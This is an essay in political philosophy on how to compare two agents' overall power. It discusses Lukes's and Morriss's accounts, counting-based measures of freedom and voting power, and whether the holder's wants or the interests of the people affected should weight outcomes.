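# Weighing outcomes by their importance when comparing how much power agents have

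## What it means to compare the overall power of two agents

In political philosophy, an agent's overall power is its total power across everything it can bring about or prevent. People often make claims about overall power, as when a columnist writes that the president's power has grown since the last election, or colleagues have a firm view of who is the strongest member of their team. Most philosophers who have tried to say what would make such claims true weigh outcomes by importance rather than count the things each agent can do, because most of what anyone can do is trivial. They then have to say whose wants or interests determine what is important.

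Suppose that in one year a president gains the authority to set tariffs without asking the legislature but loses, through a bad election, the votes needed to pass a budget. Whether the president can impose a tariff tomorrow is a yes-or-no question. In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) considers such questions fairly straightforward, although any answer is fallible until the president tries, because it depends on guesses about what would happen under various conditions. It is harder to say whether the president's power has grown overall, because that requires considering the gain and the loss together. The same difficulty arises when comparing two members of a team, one who negotiates better than anyone else and another who approves the spending. Lukes also ascribes power to states, firms, clubs and any other collective that can coordinate well enough to act, but not to structures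 or processes that are not agents.

Much of the discussion goes back to two authors, one of whom is Peter Morriss. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), he set out to establish what people mean when they talk about power, and began by asking why they have the concept at all. According to the publisher's summary of the second edition (2002), his answer is that they use it for several purposes (he names practical, moral and evaluative ones), and that for each of them power is best thought of as a form of ability.

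Lukes's book is older. *Power: A Radical View* (1974) began as a short polemic in a dispute among American social scientists over whether a ruling elite dominated their country's politics. Lukes argued that power is most effective when it is least visible, for instance when it shapes what people want so that they never form a grievance. The second edition (2005) reprinted the original text and added two chapters, one of which, "Power, Freedom and Reason", contains his account of overall power. The third edition (2021) added two more chapters, and "Power, Freedom and Reason" is still the second chapter in the latest edition (2026). That chapter owes a good deal to Morriss. Lukes says on page 65 that Morriss was the only author he could find who had asked why anyone needs the concept of power, and that he means to build on Morriss's discussion.

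### Power as an ability

Both authors came to define power as an agent's ability to bring about or prevent outcomes, whether or not the agent uses it. A president who signs every bill for four years still has the power to veto them, and legislators may draft their bills with that in mind. Lukes's general definition extends one of John Locke's, in which having power means being able to make or receive a change. Lukes adds being able to resist a change, because an agent that holds its position while its surroundings shift also has a power. A statement about power is therefore a set of conditional statements about what would happen if the holder chose to act in certain kinds of circumstances. Philosophers call properties of this sort dispositions, and another example is the fragility of a glass, which it has even if nobody ever drops it.

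Following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, Lukes describes two mistakes people make about dispositions. In both, they confuse an ability with something easier to observe.

One mistake is to equate power with its exercise, as Lukes thinks Robert Dahl did in his study of the city of New Haven in the 1950s. Dahl looked at decisions on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations, established whose preferences had prevailed in each, and inferred from these wins how power was distributed. Lukes credits Dahl and his followers with bringing precision to a vague subject, but he thinks a record of wins can badly mislead. Under an authoritarian government, writers and journalists censor themselves, so the government seldom has to suppress anything. A count of the confrontations won would therefore be close to zero for the regime with the firmest control over the press.

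The other mistake is to equate power with its means, such as wealth, status, soldiers and weapons. Kenny calls these means the vehicle of power. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam and postwar Iraq, and in Lukes's view it discovered both times that this was not the same as power.

Both mistakes are tempting when comparing totals, because victories and tanks are much easier to count than abilities. Lukes treats these counts as evidence of power. If one ministry has twice the budget of another, that is a reason to suspect that it has more power, though the suspicion may be false.

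Being able to bring things about also differs from merely having effects. Morriss distinguishes affecting something, which is altering it in any way, from effecting it, which is accomplishing it. His examples include a man who carelessly displays a full wallet and gets robbed, and a financier whose bankruptcy ruins thousands of investors (2002 edition, p. 29, quoted in the reading notes in Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?*, 2023). Both changed other people's lives without exercising any power. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2025) turns this distinction into a test of whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. The test implies, oddly but correctly, that before the robbery the man with the wallet had the power to get himself robbed. An undercover officer who wanted to catch a known mugger could use the same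 power deliberately.

Morriss also considers Alvin Goldman's example of someone who owns a machine that produces rain within six hours of the press of a button. Suppose it is going to rain anyway one morning. Morriss thinks that whether the owner then has the power to make it rain depends on why someone is asking, but that the answer is usually yes. A gardener cares whether the plants get water, and the machine's owner can ensure that they do. On this reading, an agent's power covers every outcome the agent can secure, including those that would have happened anyway.

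### Power to and power over

Many writers use "power" for something narrower, "power over", which is the ability to constrain another agent's choices and so secure compliance. Lukes requires both the constraint and the compliance (pages 83–84), so someone who imposes a constraint and meets with defiance does not have power over the person who defies it. Dahl's 1957 formula also describes power over, with A having power over B to the extent that A can make B do what B otherwise would not. Power over need not harm anybody. For example, a law that compels drivers to wear seat belts limits their choices for their own benefit.

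Power to, the ability to bring about or prevent outcomes, is a wider notion than power over. Getting someone to comply is itself an outcome, but people can also bring about a great deal without anyone's compliance. Morriss observes that we often value power simply because it gives us more control over our own lives. He also notes that people naturally contrast a prime minister's power to dissolve Parliament with an American president's lack of any such power, a comparison that does not depend on whom either of them can command. And he imagines a man, Abel, who cannot get out of a locked room. Abel can do equally little whether someone locked him in on purpose or the wind blew the door shut, but an inquiry into power over would cover only the first case.

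In 1974 Lukes rejected the focus on "power to" because he thought it lost sight of conflict, and with it the main reason for studying power. Morriss replied that anyone interested in conflict can study the power to win conflicts, or the power to kick other people around. This reply seems right, and Lukes has in effect accepted it. In his 2005 chapter he treats "power over" as a kind of "power to", and on page 65 he offers what he calls a better definition than his old one: agents' abilities to bring about significant effects, specifically by furthering their own interests or by affecting the interests of others, for better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes the change as a significant revision. Lukes acknowledges that his earlier book was at fault for dealing only with the exercise of power, and only with the kind that secures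 compliance to domination.

Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, agreed with Lukes that the old concept was flawed but argued that conceding this undermines the position Lukes still wanted to defend. Morriss suggested that Lukes could rescue his argument by realising that he was not using a concept of power at all. Their disagreement is mostly about domination, and the account of overall power in the 2005 chapter does not seem to depend on who is right.

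Not all theorists accept that one notion contains the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg regard them as different concepts that no single account should try to join. Pamela Pansardi (2012), by contrast, argued in *Power to and power over* that power to refers to social relations just as power over does, so the two phrases describe two aspects of the same social facts. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss agreed that she had made an important point about how much people depend on one another, but he denied that it changes the concept, which he said remains that of an ability.

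In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) allows an agent's ability to depend on other agents' help. He analyses social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes, in a given social setting, with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. He argues that theorists who reduce all social power to "power over" have followed Max Weber in assuming that power must involve overcoming resistance. But a minister whose bill passes because her allies are glad to vote for it has brought about an outcome without overcoming any resistance.

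The wider notion of power is the right one for comparing totals. A total that counted only power over others would leave out whatever an agent can do alone or with willing help, including some of the gravest harms. For example, an engineer who can cut off a city's water needs no one's compliance to do it, so a ranking based only on power over others might well place her below a foreman who bullies his crew.

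### The judgments behind a total

Lukes argues on pages 72–73 that reaching any figure or verdict about overall power requires two kinds of judgment. The first is about scope, or what counts as power at all. He compares this choice to the width of a lens, since one sees more power in the world through a wider lens.

A company might close a plant without considering the surrounding town, which then declines. Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects, and by that definition the decline has no bearing on how much power the company has. Lukes would count the decline if the company could have foreseen it. His own examples include decisions to raise prices or to invest, which open and close opportunities for strangers. He also counts some cases in which an agent does nothing, and the disagreement over these is sharper. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen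 guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. For the political theorist Brian Barry, people who get what they want without intervening are passive beneficiaries of what others do, and Keith Dowding calls their good fortune "systematic luck" rather than power. Abizadeh answers that every mafioso who has to plead, cajole and bribe to get the same service envies the godfather. It would be strange to conclude that the godfather has less power than they do because he doesn't have to do these things.

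Broadening the scope of the comparison raises some agents' totals more than others', because some agents get what they want mainly through deliberate action and others mainly through their position. A broader scope can therefore reverse a ranking.

Lukes's other judgment concerns significance, or how much each outcome adds to an agent's overall power. He can move air by speaking, but nobody would think him more powerful for it. The president's case is harder. Two observers may agree that setting tariffs and passing a budget are both powers in the full sense, yet disagree about whether the president ended up with more power overall, because one thinks tariffs matter more to people's lives and the other thinks budgets do. Further facts about what the president can do will not settle their dispute. Lukes concludes that assessing overall power always requires value judgments about which outcomes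 count for more. Morriss similarly holds, in a remark Lukes quotes on page 83, that people are more powerful the more important the results they can obtain.

What follows is about judging significance, and it covers scope only where scope changes what there is to weigh. Scope and significance are harder to separate than Lukes's presentation suggests. His revised definition of social power includes only abilities to bring about *significant* effects, so significance determines both which abilities count as social power and how much weight those abilities get. Someone who sets a high bar for significance will exclude many abilities from the comparison before weighing any.

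## Listing what each agent can bring about, and why a count is not enough

To compare the overall power of two agents, we start by listing what each can bring about. The length of each list depends on judgments about scope, which Lukes groups under four aspects of power: the issues, the circumstances, the agent's intentions, and whether the agent has to act (pages 74–79).

### What goes on the list

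Lukes uses the term "issue-scope" for the number of different issues an agent can decide. In his example, a minister who wins on several issues has more power, other things being equal, than one who can push through a single policy but loses on everything else. Lukes likens power over a single issue to money that its owner can spend on very few things. Yet a pressure group such as Greenpeace may still matter a great deal through its one issue. Lukes also admits that people may disagree about where one issue ends and the next begins. A minister who controls transport has one entry on her list if transport is a single issue, but three if roads, railways and ports are separate issues.

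The list also depends on the circumstances. According to Lukes, Morriss uses "ableness" for what an agent can do in the conditions that hold here and now, and "ability" for what it can do across a range of standard conditions. Lukes finds the terms artificial and prefers "context-bound" and "context-transcending", but the distinction is the same. Suppose 100 of a legislature's 101 members are evenly split on a bill. The remaining member can decide today whether it passes, so that outcome goes on the list of her ableness. If one of the bill's opponents changes sides tomorrow, it comes off. Her ability is what someone with one vote in 101 can do across the many ways the others might vote, which is not much. Conversely, a surgeon on a train with no instruments has the ability to remove an appendix but not the ableness.

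Lukes points out that an agent's context-bound ability is greatest when nobody resists, whereas its context-transcending ability is greater the more resistance it could overcome. A government without opponents may therefore have a long list of outcomes it can bring about today, yet fall at the first general strike. Which kind of ability to list depends on the purpose of the comparison. A lobbyist who has to win a vote tomorrow needs to know who can deliver it now. Someone drafting a constitution cares more about what each office could do under future governments.

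Lukes separates what an agent actually intends from what it might intend. A list of only the outcomes an agent actually intends would shrink whenever its ambitions did, so an autocrat who had grown lazy and contented would seem to have lost power. The unintended outcomes that Lukes includes are side effects like the decline of the company's town, the deference that powerful people cause without meaning to, and the influence of pollsters on an election they only want to predict. But he grants that unintended consequences that frustrate the agent's own plans may be a sign that it lacks control over events, so an unintended outcome does not automatically belong on the list.

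We can't count every outcome that an agent secures without acting, because everybody is always failing to do countless things. Lukes counts an omission only if the agent could feasibly have intervened and others could hold it responsible for not doing so. His examples, from 2005, are the refusal of the United States to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change and its absence from the International Criminal Court. Some actions, such as voting in a Soviet election, are signs of weakness. If acting is burdensome, an agent that gets the same result without acting has more power, and Lukes mentions that charisma and high status can make action unnecessary. He also notes that people sometimes defer because of misplaced fears.

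Lukes describes each of the four aspects as a pair of options, one narrow and one wide, though he says that all of them are really continua. Other things being equal, an agent has more power the closer it is to the wide end of any aspect. This helps in judging one agent, or in comparing two that decide the same issues. For example, if two officials can both settle planning disputes, the one who can do so in more circumstances, or with less sacrifice, has more power over planning. But it doesn't help in comparing that official with someone who runs the hospitals.

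### When one list contains the other

Comparing power across different issues is easy when one agent can bring about everything another can, and more. The first agent then has more power. A manager who can approve any purchase has more power than a deputy who can approve only those under £10,000. We can tell this without deciding how important the purchases are, because every outcome that adds to the deputy's power adds to the manager's too.

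Whether one list contains the other can depend on how the lists were drawn up. The president in the earlier example gained the authority to set tariffs but lost the votes needed to pass a budget. If the lists cover what the president is able to do now, only the earlier one includes passing a budget and only the later one includes setting tariffs, so neither contains the other. If they cover what the president could do given enough allies in the legislature, both include passing a budget. The later list then contains everything on the earlier one plus tariffs, so the president's power has grown. Two people might disagree about the president without noticing that they are using different kinds of list.

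But inclusion comparisons seldom apply because, as Lukes says, people most often want to compare agents who decide different issues, which may not overlap at all. Suppose that each of two agents has an even chance of being able to settle any given issue, independently of the other agent and the other issues. The chance that the first agent can settle a given issue and the second can't is one in four, so the chance that this never happens over *n* issues is (3/4)ⁿ. Counting containment in either direction, and identical lists once, one list contains the other about 44 per cent of the time with five issues but only about 0.6 per cent of the time with twenty. Real abilities tend to go together, since money and office help with many things at once, so inclusion is more common than this in practice, although real lists are also much longer than twenty issues.

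Economists who compare how much freedom different sets of options give people have met the same limit. In one of his results about markets, Amartya Sen assumed that one set offers at least as much freedom as another if and only if it contains the other. The survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* accepts the "if" without reservation but describes the "only if" as extremely strong. It is too strong for power as well. If a busker can play the violin and a prime minister can't, neither list contains the other, so a ranking based only on inclusion can't compare them. This is true however trivial the outcome that only the busker can bring about.

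### Most outcomes are trivial

If we count the entries on each list, one violin will hardly affect the totals, but most people's power will come out roughly equal. Almost everything on the lists is as trivial as the violin, or the air that Lukes moves by speaking. Someone can move the air in thousands of slightly different ways by saying different sentences, and a complete count would have to include them all. Nearly everyone can do about as many things of this sort as anyone else, and a judge's authority to impose a death sentence would add only one to an enormous total.

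Charles Taylor made a similar objection about freedom in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). He compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had abolished religion. He supposed, without having checked, that Tirana had far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Only a minority of Londoners worship in public, and mostly on one day a week, but traffic lights stop nearly all Londoners every day. If freedom depended on the number of acts a government restricts, Albania might well be the freer country. Taylor thought this was absurd and concluded that judgments of freedom depend on which purposes matter more to people.

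A defender of counting could reply that Taylor miscounted. A red light stops someone from crossing one junction for a minute, whereas a government that can suppress every church must also restrict what people say, where they meet and what they print. That may well be true of Albania. But the reply supports ranking Britain as freer only if the count happens to favour Britain, and people who think Britain was freer reached that view without counting.

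The objection applies at least as strongly to power. The engineer who runs a city's traffic lights decides many thousands of times a day who stops and who goes. A minister who can close every place of worship in the country might use that power once. Hardly anyone would agree that the engineer has more power, yet a raw count of the outcomes each controls could put the engineer well ahead.

### One arm movement or thousands of outcomes

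Even if every outcome were equally important, it wouldn't be clear how many there were. A driver who puts an arm out of the window also signals a turn, warns the cyclist behind and obeys the highway code. This could count as one outcome, or four, or thousands if every position the arm passes through is included. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a person performs a distinct act for each property their behaviour has, such as being a signal or a warning. On that view, the number of acts has no obvious upper limit.

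This matters for any measure that relies on a count. Hillel Steiner proposed measuring a person's freedom by dividing the number of listed actions the person is free to perform by the total number on the list. If someone is free to do three things out of four, the result is 0.75. But if we redescribe the one forbidden action as five actions, the result falls to three out of eight, or 0.375, although nothing in the person's life has changed. Counts of power have the same defect, because a company's ability to close a factory is one outcome, or 400 if each dismissal counts separately.

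Ian Carter tried to repair Steiner's approach in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the main defence of measuring freedom without judging which options are valuable. He began from Donald Davidson's theory that every action is a bodily movement. On this theory, putting an arm out and signalling a turn are two descriptions of one movement, and an action counts once however many descriptions it has.

Counting movements alone leaves out their consequences. Someone who can start an avalanche by clapping would count as no freer than someone who claps in a living room. So Carter weights each movement by the amount of space and time that it and its foreseeable consequences take up. To keep the number of possible movements finite, he divides space and time into a grid of small units. If two movements would lead to the same events, as when someone could fire the same shot with either hand, he counts the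 shared events only once. A person's freedom is the weighted total of the movements open to them, divided by the weighted total that would be open if nothing prevented any of them.

Carter's method seems to deal with the description problem, since a region of space is the same size whatever anyone calls the events in it. It also handles Lukes's example rather well, because moving a little air takes up little room and so gets little weight. But physical size is a poor guide to importance in general. A radio amateur's signal foreseeably spreads through a region far larger than any city, yet nobody thinks this gives him more power than a mayor. Some large powers, such as a central bank's power over interest rates, do have large physical effects. The measure would get such cases right, but only because importance and size happen to coincide.

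The same difficulty arises when Carter tries to explain why a varied set of options gives more freedom than a set of near-duplicates. He argues that near-duplicates mostly occupy the same region of space and time, so they add little to the total. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* (Shnayderman, 2016) objects that the variety of someone's options seems to depend on how *significantly* they differ, which is a judgment of value. Two crosses an inch apart on a ballot paper are physically almost the same action. Unless the vote is decisive, they may also have nearly the same consequences, yet many people would regard the choice between them as one of the most significant they have.

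### Whether Carter's reasons apply to power

Carter could accept much of this, because he isn't trying to measure importance. As the philosopher Michael Garnett explains, Carter distinguishes the value a liberty has because of what it allows someone to do, such as practise a religion or cross the street, from the value it has simply as liberty. He calls the first its specific value and the second its non-specific value. If freedom has non-specific value, we have a reason to want to know how much of it someone has in total, whatever it is freedom to do. We then need to ask whether power has non-specific value too.

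Carter's most practical argument is that people's aims change, so it is useful to be free to do many things before knowing which of them one will want. This applies quite well to power, since an agent that doesn't know what it will want next year has reason to prefer broad abilities, and people it might affect have a matching reason to be wary of them. But an agent can be unsure which abilities will matter without thinking they are all equally likely to. Someone preparing for an uncertain future would still value being able to borrow money more than being able to whistle. The argument supports counting breadth towards an agent's power, as Lukes already does with issue-scope, but not giving every ability equal weight.

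Carter also appeals to the joy a prisoner feels on release, which doesn't depend on having any particular plan. People may feel something similar when they gain power. But this feeling reflects the holder's point of view, and many people who ask about power are asking about someone else's. A tenant who wants to know how much power her landlord has isn't asking how pleasant that power is to have.

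Carter also argues that a liberal state shouldn't rank its citizens' ways of life, and often can't know which options are meaningful to whom. This is a good reason for a state to be cautious when it distributes liberties. It matters less to someone who asks whether the mayor or the water company has more power in a town, since that person isn't distributing anything and wants to know who can do more that matters to the people living there. Even Morriss's evaluative purpose, judging a whole society by the power its people have, doesn't seem to require this neutrality. As Lukes reports it, one of the questions Morriss has in mind is how far citizens have the power to meet their own needs and wants, and answering it already means focusing on some outcomes over others. Carter's worry still holds in part, because whoever chooses the weights may impose their own values on everyone else. That is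 a reason to choose the weights carefully, but not to treat all outcomes as equally important.

Carter's remaining argument is that autonomy, or living a life of one's own making, requires having options as such, including unwise ones. Some power contributes to autonomy, particularly control over one's own affairs. But people don't need to be able to raise other people's rents to live autonomously, and comparisons of power are often about abilities of that kind.

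Carter's reasons therefore apply to power only in part, and mostly to power over one's own life. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, is more open to the idea that power has non-specific value, though he says that to his knowledge nobody has analysed it properly. He also gives a reason not to treat a measure of freedom as a measure of power. He defines power as the ability to force an outcome, and freedom as being unprevented from doing or having something. Having the power to do something therefore implies being free to do it, but not the reverse. For example, millions of people are free to become prime minister, since nobody would stop them, but very few have the power to make it happen.

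Braham's best example of non-specific value is voting. People who design a committee's rules usually care how much voting power each member gets, even though they don't know what the committee will vote on. Voting power is also the one area where counting is well established. Braham and Steffen (2002) describe the Banzhaf measure and several rivals in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*. The Banzhaf measure counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given voter left, and divides this number by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of voters.

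Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cy have 50, 49 and 1 votes in a company, and that a proposal needs 51. The winning coalitions are Ann and Bob, Ann and Cy, and all three together. Ann is critical in all of them, so she scores 3/4. Bob is critical only in the coalition of Ann and Bob, and Cy only in the coalition of Ann and Cy, because Ann needs just one of them to win. Each of them scores 1/4. The count is useful here because it shows that Bob's 49 votes give him no more voting power than Cy gets from one.

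Counting works here because the voting rules fix the units in advance and the three voters are deciding exactly the same things, so neither the triviality objection nor the description objection applies. But the measure does not account for what the vote is about, so it cannot be used to compare voters in different bodies. Each member of a three-person committee that decides by simple majority scores 1/2, whether the committee is choosing flowers for a village fête or deciding whether to go to war. Braham also cites Brian Barry's warning that a committee whose members loved the process and had no interest in any particular outcome would be frustrating.

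### A theorem about counting

Counting also has a more formal defence, from two economists who didn't much like it. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank sets of mutually exclusive options by how much freedom of choice each set gives an agent. They proposed three axioms that all look reasonable.

- **No choice:** any two sets with a single option each give equal freedom, because neither gives any choice.
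- **Expansion:** two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare with each other.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only transitive ranking that satisfies these axioms is the one based on the number of options. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C.

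An example shows how this result follows from the axioms. By the no-choice axiom, having only a train to travel by gives the same freedom as having only a bicycle. If a car is added to both, independence implies that {train, car} ranks equal to {bicycle, car}. A car alone also ranks equal to a ferry alone, so adding a bicycle to each shows that {bicycle, car} ranks equal to {bicycle, ferry}. Therefore {train, car} ranks equal to {bicycle, ferry}, although they have no option in common. The same reasoning shows that all pairs rank equally. By the expansion axiom, {train, car} ranks above {train}. Adding a bicycle to both shows that {train, car, bicycle} ranks above {train, bicycle}, and since all pairs rank equally, any three options rank above any two. Repeating these steps gives the result for finite sets of any size.

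Pattanaik and Xu called counting a naive principle. As van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, whose conclusion is so implausible that at least one of the axioms must be rejected. They suspected that the independence axiom was at fault. Under the no-choice axiom, having only a train offers as much freedom of choice as having only a blue car. Under independence, the two remain equal when a red car is added to each, so {train, red car} offers as much freedom as {blue car, red car}. But someone who can choose between a train and a car surely has more choice than someone who can choose only the colour of the car.

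Sen blamed the no-choice axiom instead. The survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* quotes his example of going home from the office. In one case he may only walk, and in the other he may only hop on one leg. He thought it absurd to say that both cases give him the same effective freedom, since he would much rather walk. A similar argument works against the expansion axiom, since someone who can already walk home gains little from being allowed to hop. On Sen's view, judging how much effective freedom a set of options gives requires considering what the person prefers.

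Van Hees shows that it is hard to fix the count by giving more credit to options that differ more from those already available, a method that would not rely on anyone's preferences. In his example, the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and a new holiday adds more the further it is from the nearest one already in the set. By the no-choice axiom, a one-week holiday alone ranks equal to a four-week holiday alone. If we add the three-week holiday to each, {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}, because three is further from one than from four. If we then add the two-week holiday, which is one week from the nearest member of either set, {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday before the three-week one, the same rules rank {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result. Van Hees gets a similar contradiction if he uses the distance from the furthest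 option instead.

Van Hees thinks that preferences bear on how *valuable* someone's freedom is, but that one can say how much freedom there is without them. Someone might defend a raw count of power in the same way, by saying that the traffic engineer really does have more power than the minister and that the minister's is merely more important. This is consistent, but it isn't what people mean by "more power" when they say that the minister has more. Their reason for saying so is the importance of what he can do.

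A count that leaves out importance isn't neutral either. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) describes Pattanaik and Xu's ranking as one in which every option has the same intrinsic value. Counting therefore gives options equal weights, which need defending like any others. Some formal measures of an AI agent's power also use equal weights, treating all the goals the agent might have alike.

The independence axiom fails even more clearly for power than for freedom. If one machine must launch a missile and another must whistle, one can reasonably say that neither has any power in the sense that involves choosing, so the no-choice axiom is acceptable here. If each machine can also do nothing, the independence axiom implies that they are still equal, yet one can now decide whether a city survives and the other can decide whether there is a whistle. The same added option gives far more power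 to the machine with the missile, and explaining why requires mentioning the people in the city.

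## Deciding whose wants or interests set the weights

Morriss remarks that people are more powerful the more important the results they can obtain (2002, p. 89, which Lukes quotes). This needs to specify whom the results are important to, because the same result can be important to one person and trivial to another. A missile matters more than a whistle to the people who live where it would land, but it may matter much less to whoever launches it, and hardly at all to someone on another continent.

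In a hypothetical town, Hana runs the only theatre and decides who gets the parts, while Piet owns 300 flats and decides who has to leave them. An actor who owns her own home has good reason to think Hana is more powerful. Most other residents would say Piet is. Piet inherited the flats and hardly cares who lives in them. All these people could agree on what Hana and Piet can do and still weigh it differently.

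### What the comparison is for

Knowing why someone wants the comparison helps in choosing between these points of view. Morriss identifies three purposes for talking about power (practical, moral and evaluative), and different people need the comparison for each.

Someone with a practical purpose needs to know who can help them or get in their way. Abizadeh describes this purpose as finding out over whom it would be useful to have power. The weights should come from the person asking, since anyone else's might lead them to approach the wrong person. The actor should use her own weights and build a relationship with Hana. A tenants' association has the same kind of purpose but asks on behalf of several hundred people, so its weights should reflect what matters to them. Someone choosing between two jobs may ask which would give her more power. Since she is asking about her own power, the weights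 should come from her own aims.

If we compare power to decide who is morally responsible for what has happened, the holder's wants would be a bad guide to the weights. If Piet's agent evicts a family in January, Piet's lack of interest in the flats doesn't reduce his share of the blame. The eviction is serious because of what it does to the family, so the weights should come from the people whose lives the holder could have changed.

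People are usually blamed for particular outcomes, and assigning that blame seldom requires knowing anyone's overall power. Overall power matters more for what the political theorist Clarissa Hayward and Lukes call political responsibility in *nobody to shoot* (2012). People can share this responsibility for an outcome that many contributed to, even if none of them was at fault. If rents have risen across a town, it makes sense to expect the most from those who could do the most about it, which again means the most for the tenants.

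Someone evaluating a whole society may ask how far citizens can meet their own needs and wants. Each citizen's abilities, such as a tenant's ability to heat her flat, are then weighted by that citizen's own needs and wants. The evaluator may also ask how far people are at one another's mercy. This requires weighting what Piet can do, such as cutting off the heating, by what it would mean for his tenants.

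Two critics with the same purpose may still use different weights. Morriss remarks (2002, p. 205) that the utilitarian and the romantic are not disagreeing, which seems right if they want the comparison for different ends. Suppose the utilitarian rates a society by whether people can get what makes them content, and the romantic by whether they can live intensely and express themselves. The utilitarian may find that people in a comfortable suburb have more power than people in a poor artists' quarter, and the romantic may find the reverse, without contradicting each other. They do disagree about what makes a life good, but further study of who can do what would not resolve that disagreement.

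Some choices of weights are still better than others. Once people have said what a comparison is for, we can criticise their weights for not serving that purpose. For example, a government might claim to measure its citizens' power but weight their abilities by how useful those abilities are to the government.

### The holder's wants

Power is useful largely because it helps people get what they want, and several writers have built this into their definitions of power. Lukes names Alvin Goldman (1972, 1974) as one of many who think that power involves "getting what one wants".

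If this describes what actually happens, it is what Braham calls success, and he shows that an agent can have complete success without any power. A slave who wants exactly what his master wants will always get what he wants, although he may be entirely powerless. He may even be content because he is powerless, if he has stopped wanting anything he thinks he can't have.

Goldman's account avoids this result because it relies on hypothetical wants. An agent has power over an issue if the issue would go whichever way the agent wanted. If the slave wanted a day's rest and his master wanted him in the fields, he would be in the fields. Abizadeh likewise describes the core of power as the capacity to obtain what one *might* want. He applies this idea to John Stuart Mill, whom Victorian law gave arbitrary power over his wife. Mill deplored this power and perhaps refused to use it, but he couldn't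 free her from it without a change in the law, and he would have got his way if he had wanted to. Both accounts therefore rightly allow that an agent who wants little can have a great deal of power.

Goldman's conditional determines which outcomes belong on the agent's list, but not how much each should add to the total. If we weigh every outcome by how much the holder wants it, Piet's ability to evict 300 households counts for less than his ability to tell a reed warbler from a marsh warbler. If he turns greedy in middle age, his power rises sharply by this measure, even though he can't do anything new. An autocrat who grew lazy and contented would again seem to have lost power.

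Using hypothetical wants doesn't solve this problem. Piet might come to care very much about anything, from evictions to whistling. If we weight each outcome by how much he would want it if he cared about it, all outcomes get about the same weight, and we are back to a raw count. We could consider only the wants he is likely to acquire, but then a landlord who was certain to stay indifferent would count as having little power over his tenants' homes. Or we could consider only the wants that anyone in his position would have good reason to have, but the good reasons for caring about evictions come mostly from what evictions do to tenants.

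### The interests of the people affected

Lukes thinks the most natural way to judge an outcome's significance is by its effects on people's interests, meaning roughly what is important in their lives. He suggests on page 80 that most people would say a judge who can sentence people to death has greater power than one who can't, even if the second judge has a wider range of lesser sentences. Someone who only counted sentences could reach the opposite conclusion, because a judge who can impose thirty kinds of fine, curfew and prison term has more options than one who can choose only between prison, death and release. The death penalty outweighs the extra options because of its effect on the person sentenced, whether or not either judge enjoys passing sentence.

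Lukes also thinks that the Mafia, where it holds sway, has greater power than other influential groups, organisations and government agencies, in part because it can inflict greater harms and bestow greater benefits. A licensing office may settle far more matters in a year than the local boss does, but only the boss can have someone killed or rescue a failing business overnight. The words "in part" leave room for other sources of the Mafia's power, such as how much resistance it can overcome. Lukes likewise ranks media magnates above advertisers and rock stars.

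This standard makes a holder's power depend on other people's circumstances. Suppose a village's only pharmacist can refuse to dispense insulin, and then someone discovers a cure for diabetes. The pharmacist can still refuse, but nobody needs insulin any more, so she has less power than before although she hasn't changed. The villagers would agree that she has lost power, since she can no longer endanger anyone's life by refusing. This differs from the result that counted against using Piet's wants, where his power grew merely because he became greedy. Greed makes Piet more likely to use the power he has over his tenants, but it doesn't let him do anything to them that he couldn't do before.

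If we considered only other people's interests, however, we would ignore the power to change one's own life. If a man alone on an island recovers the use of his legs, he can fish, climb and explore, but by this standard he would be no more powerful than before. This would be a serious mistake when judging a society. Laws that let married women keep their earnings and choose their work gave them power mainly over their own lives, and a measure that ignored this might capture little besides the power their husbands lost.

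Lukes avoids the problem by including the agent's own interests among those that matter (page 73). He says we normally assume power furthers its holder's interests, though he cites Susan Strange's discussion of how US financial power can backfire. Apart from that assumption, he judges the extent of power by its impact on others.

The simplest way to combine these points is to treat the holder as one of the affected people and count him equally with everyone else. The islander then gains power by recovering the use of his legs, though a surgeon who can do the same for hundreds of patients has more. Piet's birdwatching also counts, as something that matters to one resident out of thousands. People with a practical purpose can still leave the holder out. For example, a tenant who wants to know what Piet could do to her doesn't need to know how good he is at spotting birds.

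### Power and luck

Even if the holder's wants don't set the weights, they may help determine what counts as power at all. Brian Barry's article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" (1980) started a long argument about this. Lukes and Haglund report in *Power and Luck* (2005) that Barry takes power to be an individual's ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction he desires. He defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try.

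Suppose a supermarket chain and a farmer have each applied for planning permission. The chain's chance of approval is 0.8 if it does nothing and 0.9 if it lobbies the council. The farmer's chance is 0.1 if he does nothing and 0.6 if he lobbies. The chain is more likely to get what it wants, but its luck is 0.8 and its decisiveness only 0.1, whereas the farmer's luck is 0.1 and his decisiveness is 0.5.

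These figures describe a single council. To compare the two applicants' power, Barry would ask how each would fare against councils with other preferences, because he thinks actors have more power the more opposition they can overcome. The farmer may be decisive here only because one wavering councillor happens to like him, and the supermarket may be able to win over councils that would reject the farmer outright. In Lukes and Haglund's illustration, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more than Costa Rica's do, this makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Barry also defended the distinction between power and luck in his review of Morriss's book, *The Uses of 'Power'* (1988).

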